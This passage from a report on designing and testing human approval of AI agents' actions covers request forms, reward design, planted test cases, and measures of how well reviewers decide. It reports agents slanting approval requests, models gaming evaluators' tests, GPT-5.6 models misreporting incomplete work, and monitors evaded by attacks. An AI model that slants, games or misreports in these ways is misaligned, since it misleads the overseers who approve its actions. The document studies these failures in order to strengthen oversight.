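A change in training could make slanted requests rarer, whereas the other safeguards are meant to catch them. The reward should depend on both whether the action turned out to be right and whether the request described it accurately. An agent that writes "I could not confirm this account" and is refused should earn at least as much reward as one that gets a sound payment approved.

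A partial change may not be enough. Suppose a developer still gives one point for each approval, audits a share *a* of requests, catches a share *d* of the slanted ones it audits, and deducts *F* points for each. An honest request for a bad action earns nothing because the reviewer refuses it. Slanting it stops paying only when

*a* × *d* × *F* > 1

With 10% of requests audited and a checker that catches 87% of slanted ones, the deduction has to exceed about 11.5 points. It also punishes only what the checker catches, so a model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to slant requests in ways the checker overlooks, much as Wen and colleagues' models learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' tests. Developers should therefore keep some audits out of training entirely and use them only to measure whether honesty has improved.

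According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful. It then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. Nobody outside the company can tell how they would have behaved without the training. A long but feasible review also differs from an impossible task, so an agent may learn to admit that it can't do something without learning to admit that it stopped early.

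Most offices buy their agents and can't retrain them, but they can still decide what to reward. If an office ranks agents or settings by approval rate, it will tend to choose the ones that present their requests most favourably, even if nobody trains a model. OpenAI's researchers have noted that an agent intent on its task may treat approval as an obstacle, and an approval target gives the people who configure the agent a reason to do the same. The share of requests that hold up under audit is a better measure, although it takes longer to collect.

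## Putting the request together and testing it

The agent's original request for the supplier payment took 32 words:

> The supplier has emailed its new bank details, and its invoice matches our order in full. The €48,200 is therefore due and can go to the new account today. I recommend approval.

The version below has fixed fields. Software fills them in from the trusted record and links each entry to its source. The last column gives the basis for including each field: experiments on approving agents' actions ("agents"), research on other tasks ("other fields"), or reasoning alone.

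| Field | Entry for the supplier payment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay €48,200 to the account ending 7731. | Agents |
| Instruction | "Telephone the supplier before paying a changed account." | Agents |
| Consequence | The full amount goes to an account number taken from an email. The supplier portal lists a different account. The bank can rarely recover such a payment. | Agents |
| Evidence | New account: one email, whose sender nobody has confirmed. Old account: the supplier portal, which is usually right, and earlier payments. Debt: the invoice and the order match. | Other fields |
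| Not checked | Who owns the new account. The call log has no call to the supplier since the email arrived, but staff sometimes forget to log calls. | Other fields |
| Probability | About 90% that the account belongs to the supplier, 10% that it does not. Basis: 36 of the last 40 emailed changes were genuine, so the true rate could be 77% to 96%. A call would change the estimate. | Other fields |
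| Objection | A thief would send the same email, and the log does not show the call that the rule requires. | Other fields |
| Choices | Hold until someone calls the number on file. Approve this payment only. Refuse this payment. With no answer by the deadline, the software holds the payment. | Reasoning |

At 240 words a minute, the form takes about 45 seconds to read. That is a short time to spend approving a €48,200 payment but too long for renaming a file, where the first three rows would be enough. Any rationale goes below the form.

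The consequence row ends with whether anyone could undo the payment, because Salerno and colleagues suggest making recoverability visible in the prompt. The choices row offers approval of "this payment only" because, as *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) explains, an agent may reuse a lasting permission from early in a session for something riskier later. The paper's system, ConLeash, lets a user who approves reading one file choose whether to extend the permission to the whole folder, and asks again when a call goes beyond what the user allowed. The narrowest permission is right for a new bank account, so approving the payment must not also save the account number in the supplier's file, where software would treat it as established the next time.

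### How strong the support is

Nobody appears to have tested the whole form on reviewers. The first three rows come closest because Hossain and colleagues included them all in their ledger, but their experiment added information in bundles. The 95% interval for the fall in unsafe approvals from showing the exact action would run from about −1 to 24 percentage points, even if all the decisions were independent. The experiment added the user's instruction together with the full log, so the instruction's separate effect is unknown. It added the consequence statement last, and the effect of that statement could be zero.

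The evidence for the rows marked "other fields" comes from tasks other than approving an agent's actions. Intelligence officers graded reports, players in laboratory games guessed what a sender was withholding, and members of the public read forecasts. The evidence for the objection row comes from fact-checking and debate, where the results were mixed. If the form has to be shorter, the objection is the first row to cut, because it mostly repeats facts from the rows above it.

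Eight rows might also work less well than three, because a reviewer who skims may miss the row that matters. Only a test can show how often that happens.

### Comparing formats that contain the same facts

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking human oversight. An auditor can work through a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists, or can measure whether overseers actually detect bad outputs and intervene. Checklists are easy to apply but may certify oversight that doesn't work. For example, an office could tick off all eight rows of the form and still have reviewers who approve everything. Experiments take more resources, and their results may not carry over to another setting.

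The first test, which needs no reviewers, is to refuse a request in a contained copy of the system and check that the action does not happen. Jarmak also recommends removing each component the approval step depends on, letting requests time out, and trying to carry out the action by another route. Jarmak's own approval queue failed such an audit because missing components let scripts bypass the step where a person should have decided.

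Two formats being compared should contain the same facts. Otherwise, one group may do better only because it had more information. To test the "not checked" row, for example, one group could see it on the screen while the other finds the same entries in the linked log.

An office should also test whether polished writing makes reviewers more likely to approve a request. It can take a mix of sound and bad requests, write a polished and a clumsy version of each with identical facts, and give each reviewer one version at random. If reviewers approve more of the bad requests when the writing is polished, the format is failing at its main purpose, which is to help them judge requests on the facts.

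Some of the summaries should be wrong, and Hossain and colleagues' figures show why. Suppose that reviewers approve every bad request whose consequence statement is falsely reassuring, and 24.2% of the other bad requests. If the monitor misses a share *m* of bad requests, then

unsafe approval rate = (1 − *m*) × 24.2% + *m* × 100%

People who read the full log had an unsafe approval rate of 32.5%. The ledger improves on this only while *m* is below about 11%. The monitor's miss rate of 5.8% in the main test would give an unsafe approval rate of 28.6%. Under attacks designed to evade it, the monitor missed a quarter of cumulative violations. If all of these had produced reassuring statements, the unsafe approval rate would be about 43%. Real reviewers would presumably catch some of these violations, and the experiment should measure how many.

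### Planted requests

Airports already test baggage screeners with planted threats, because real weapons are too rare to judge a screener's performance by. A system called threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, records whether the screener reports the threat, and gives feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they resume work if they fall below a minimum hit rate. At the airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats.

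In the same study, 51 professional screeners rated 600 of these images and judged 34% to have a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images with loose items in a tray but only 8% for those with a bag. This is a weakness in the method because a screener who learns to recognise fakes can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure is hard to reconcile with an 88% hit rate, although the two come from different settings.

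An office can make convincing test requests by altering real ones, for example by changing the account number in a past payment and letting the usual software build the approval screen. As in Anthropic's experiment, approving a test request must do no harm. The office should tell reviewers in advance that some requests will be tests, and should identify each test after they answer it.

Planted test cases may also improve reviewers' performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among L shapes. A T appeared in only 10% of the real trials. When the researchers mixed 50 extra trials, each with a T and feedback, into 250 real ones, students found more of the Ts in the real trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. A second experiment used two targets, and the benefit was larger for whichever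 target the extra trials showed more often. Planting only fraudulent payments may therefore do little to help reviewers notice an overshared document.

Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Planted cases are a sound way to measure reviewers, but for the most dangerous actions a second reviewer may protect the office at least as well.

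### Discrimination and readiness to refuse

A reviewer can stop more bad requests by getting better at recognising them, or simply by refusing more often. Signal detection theory separates the two, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to human oversight. Here, refusing a bad request is a hit and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, the two measures are

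*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(97.5%) is 1.96. Discrimination, *d*′, is zero for someone who refuses good and bad requests equally often. The criterion, *c*, is positive when someone leans towards approval and negative when they lean towards refusal.

With the short prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers refused 54 of 120 bad requests and 10 of 120 harmless ones. That gives z(0.450) = −0.126 and z(0.083) = −1.383, so *d*′ is 1.26 and *c* is 0.75. The same calculation for all four screens gives:

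| Screen | Discrimination (*d*′) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact action | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Reviewers with the fuller screens were better at telling bad requests from harmless ones, and they were also more willing to refuse. If reviewers with the short prompt had refused harmless requests as often as the ledger group did (14.2% of the time), but had been no better at telling the two apart, they would have approved about 43% of the bad requests instead of 55%. Greater willingness to refuse can therefore account for roughly 12 points of the 31-point drop in bad requests approved between the first screen and the last, and better discrimination for the other 19.

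These figures are uncertain. If every decision were independent, the 95% interval for the rise in *d*′ from the first screen to the last would run from about 0 to 1.1, and the interval for the fall in the criterion from 0.3 to 0.8. The fall in the criterion is the statistically firmer of the two changes. (Refusals of harmless requests alone rose only from 10 to 17 out of 120, which could be chance.)

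Being readier to refuse isn't a fault in itself. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best criterion, which depends on how rare errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. For approvals it becomes

β = (share harmless ÷ share bad) × (loss from a mistaken refusal ÷ loss from a bad approval)

best *c* = ln β ÷ *d*′

Half of the requests in the experiment were bad, so the short-prompt group's criterion of 0.75 made sense only if a mistaken refusal did about 2.6 times as much harm as a bad approval. Few offices would weigh the two errors that way. The ledger group's criterion implies a ratio of about 1.4, so their greater readiness to refuse was probably an improvement.

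In the supplier payment example, about 10% of emailed account changes are fraudulent. If paying late costs €300, a mistaken approval does about 160 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. The best criterion for a reviewer as discerning as the ledger group is therefore about −1.6, which means holding most of these payments, including genuine ones. The telephone rule has the same effect.

A test that reports only accuracy can miss a change in people's criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they say yes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people decided whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present. People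 who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same criterion as people with no AI, but they took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation. Knowing more about the task made people better at telling whether the theme was present, but it did not stop recommendations from lowering their criterion.

When an office calculates these measures for one person, rates of 0% or 100% are common and make z infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. A reviewer who refuses all six bad requests and none of six harmless ones then has rates of 6.5 ÷ 7 and 0.5 ÷ 7, and a *d*′ of 2.9. Twelve decisions are too few to distinguish an excellent reviewer from a good one.

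### Rare dangers and long sessions

Sessions in Hossain and colleagues' study lasted about 20 minutes, whereas an office needs results for hundreds of requests with hardly any bad ones.

In visual search, the prevalence effect can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%, according to earlier research reviewed in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). The main cause is a change in the criterion, while discrimination stays about the same. If the same happened with approvals, and the rarity of bad requests raised the ledger group's criterion from 0.19 to 1.0, the group would approve about 55% of bad requests instead of 24%, and refuse 3% of harmless ones instead of 14%. The unsafe approval rate would then match that of the short prompt in the original experiment, even though the screen would be no worse.

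A test should therefore randomly assign people to different rates of bad requests, such as one in two, one in ten and one in fifty, and give them the same feedback they would get at work. In several studies described by Caruso and colleagues, rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Being told many times in a row that "nothing here" was correct seems to teach people to expect nothing. Most reviewers never get such feedback on real requests, so a test that provides it every time may exaggerate their reluctance.

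Fatigue needs to be measured separately. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, but *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that people reading mammograms mostly improved as they went on. The paper suggests that mammograms are more varied than the radar screens used in the classic vigilance studies, that readers can take as long as they need, and that they may care about the outcome. A reviewer in an accounts office has some of these advantages, but may lose them when a queue is waiting.

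Planted requests should appear at random points, with some early and some late for each reviewer, so that testers can compare each person's early and late decisions. The number of requests should vary too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more requests to a reviewer who is getting tired can make a system less safe, and that it is safest to ask about only some actions. An office could find its own limit by giving some reviewers 20 requests a session and others 100.

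### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose a second study set out to confirm that the ledger reduces unsafe approvals from 32.5% to 24.2% compared with the full log. The usual formula for the number of bad requests per format is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.219 + 0.183) ÷ 0.083² ≈ 460

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Hossain and colleagues had 120 such decisions per format, which gave them only about a 30% chance, so their failure to confirm an effect is weak evidence against it.

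The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, but a careless person tends to be careless repeatedly. If each person judges *k* bad requests, and answers from the same person have a correlation of *r*, the requirement grows by a factor of

1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*

If each person reviews six bad requests, and we assume a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same person, the study would need about 690 decisions per format, or 115 people instead of the original 20. Reusing the same scenarios for everyone adds a similar complication, because decisions about the same scenario may also be correlated.

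A study needs even more decisions to show that a format does little harm to legitimate work. If the true approval rate for harmless requests is 87% with both formats, the study needs about 710 decisions on such requests per format to have an 80% chance of ruling out a drop in that rate of more than five percentage points.

Testing takes many more participants when bad requests are as rare as they are in real use. With one bad request per person, as in Anthropic's experiment, comparing the log with the ledger would take about 460 people per format. A compromise is to give each person 100 requests, five of them bad. Each session would last 55 minutes at the ledger group's median pace, and the test would need 92 people per format before allowing for correlated answers.

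An ordinary office can't run a test this large, because at two planted bad requests a week it would need more than four years to collect 460 for one format. It could detect a much larger improvement, such as a fall from 50% to 20%, with about 36 planted requests per format, which would take 18 weeks for each. Vendors with many customers can test small improvements more easily, and offices should ask them for the results.

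### The Brier score

A reviewer's confidence matters if the office passes doubtful cases to a second person. The Brier score measures how well confidence matches results:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a person's stated confidence that a decision was right and the outcome, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Hathidara's reward for training agents to predict their own success uses the same squared error.

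In Hossain and colleagues' study, the score fell from 0.210 with the short prompt to 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the ledger. They describe confidence with the ledger as better calibrated than with the log. However, the score also falls when people are simply right more often. Consider someone who states the same confidence every time, equal to their true accuracy *a*. Their score is *a* × (1 − *a*):

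- At the short-prompt group's accuracy of 68.3%, it is 0.216.
- At the ledger group's accuracy of 80.8%, it is 0.155.

The actual scores were only 0.006 and 0.012 better than these. Greater accuracy alone would produce more than 90% of the improvement from the first screen to the last, so the scores give little evidence about whether reviewers knew which of their decisions were wrong.

A test should also report the average confidence of people who approved bad requests, because misplaced confidence rose when people used Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new interface.

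The same check applies to the form's probability row. If 90% of emailed account changes are genuine, an agent that writes "90%" on every one gets a Brier score of 0.09. Adjusting the figure from case to case helps only if the score falls below 0.09.

### Signs of failure in use

After an office adopts a format, its logs can reveal problems between tests:

- **Very short decision times.** Nobody can read a 45-second form in three seconds. But "Speed is not negligence", as Jarmak puts it, and an experienced clerk may need only the two account numbers. The office should check whether quick approvals include more of the planted requests.
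- **Approval rates that do not vary with risk.** If reviewers approve 97% of payments to changed accounts and 97% of file renames, they may not be distinguishing between them. Software that has already removed the dangerous payments would produce the same pattern.
- **Unopened evidence.** Approvals with a missing check are a particular concern when the reviewer neither opened a record nor asked a question.
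- **A falling catch rate.** The office should compare planted requests early and late in the day, and from month to month.
- **More standing permissions.** By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five points every five weeks. Some of these rules are sensible, but a rapid rise suggests that people are trying to escape the prompts.

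One reviewer's results are a poor basis for discipline, because someone who catches seven of ten planted requests could have a true catch rate anywhere from 40% to 89%. Pooled results for a team are more reliable. If the whole team misses a planted request, the fault is probably in the screen.
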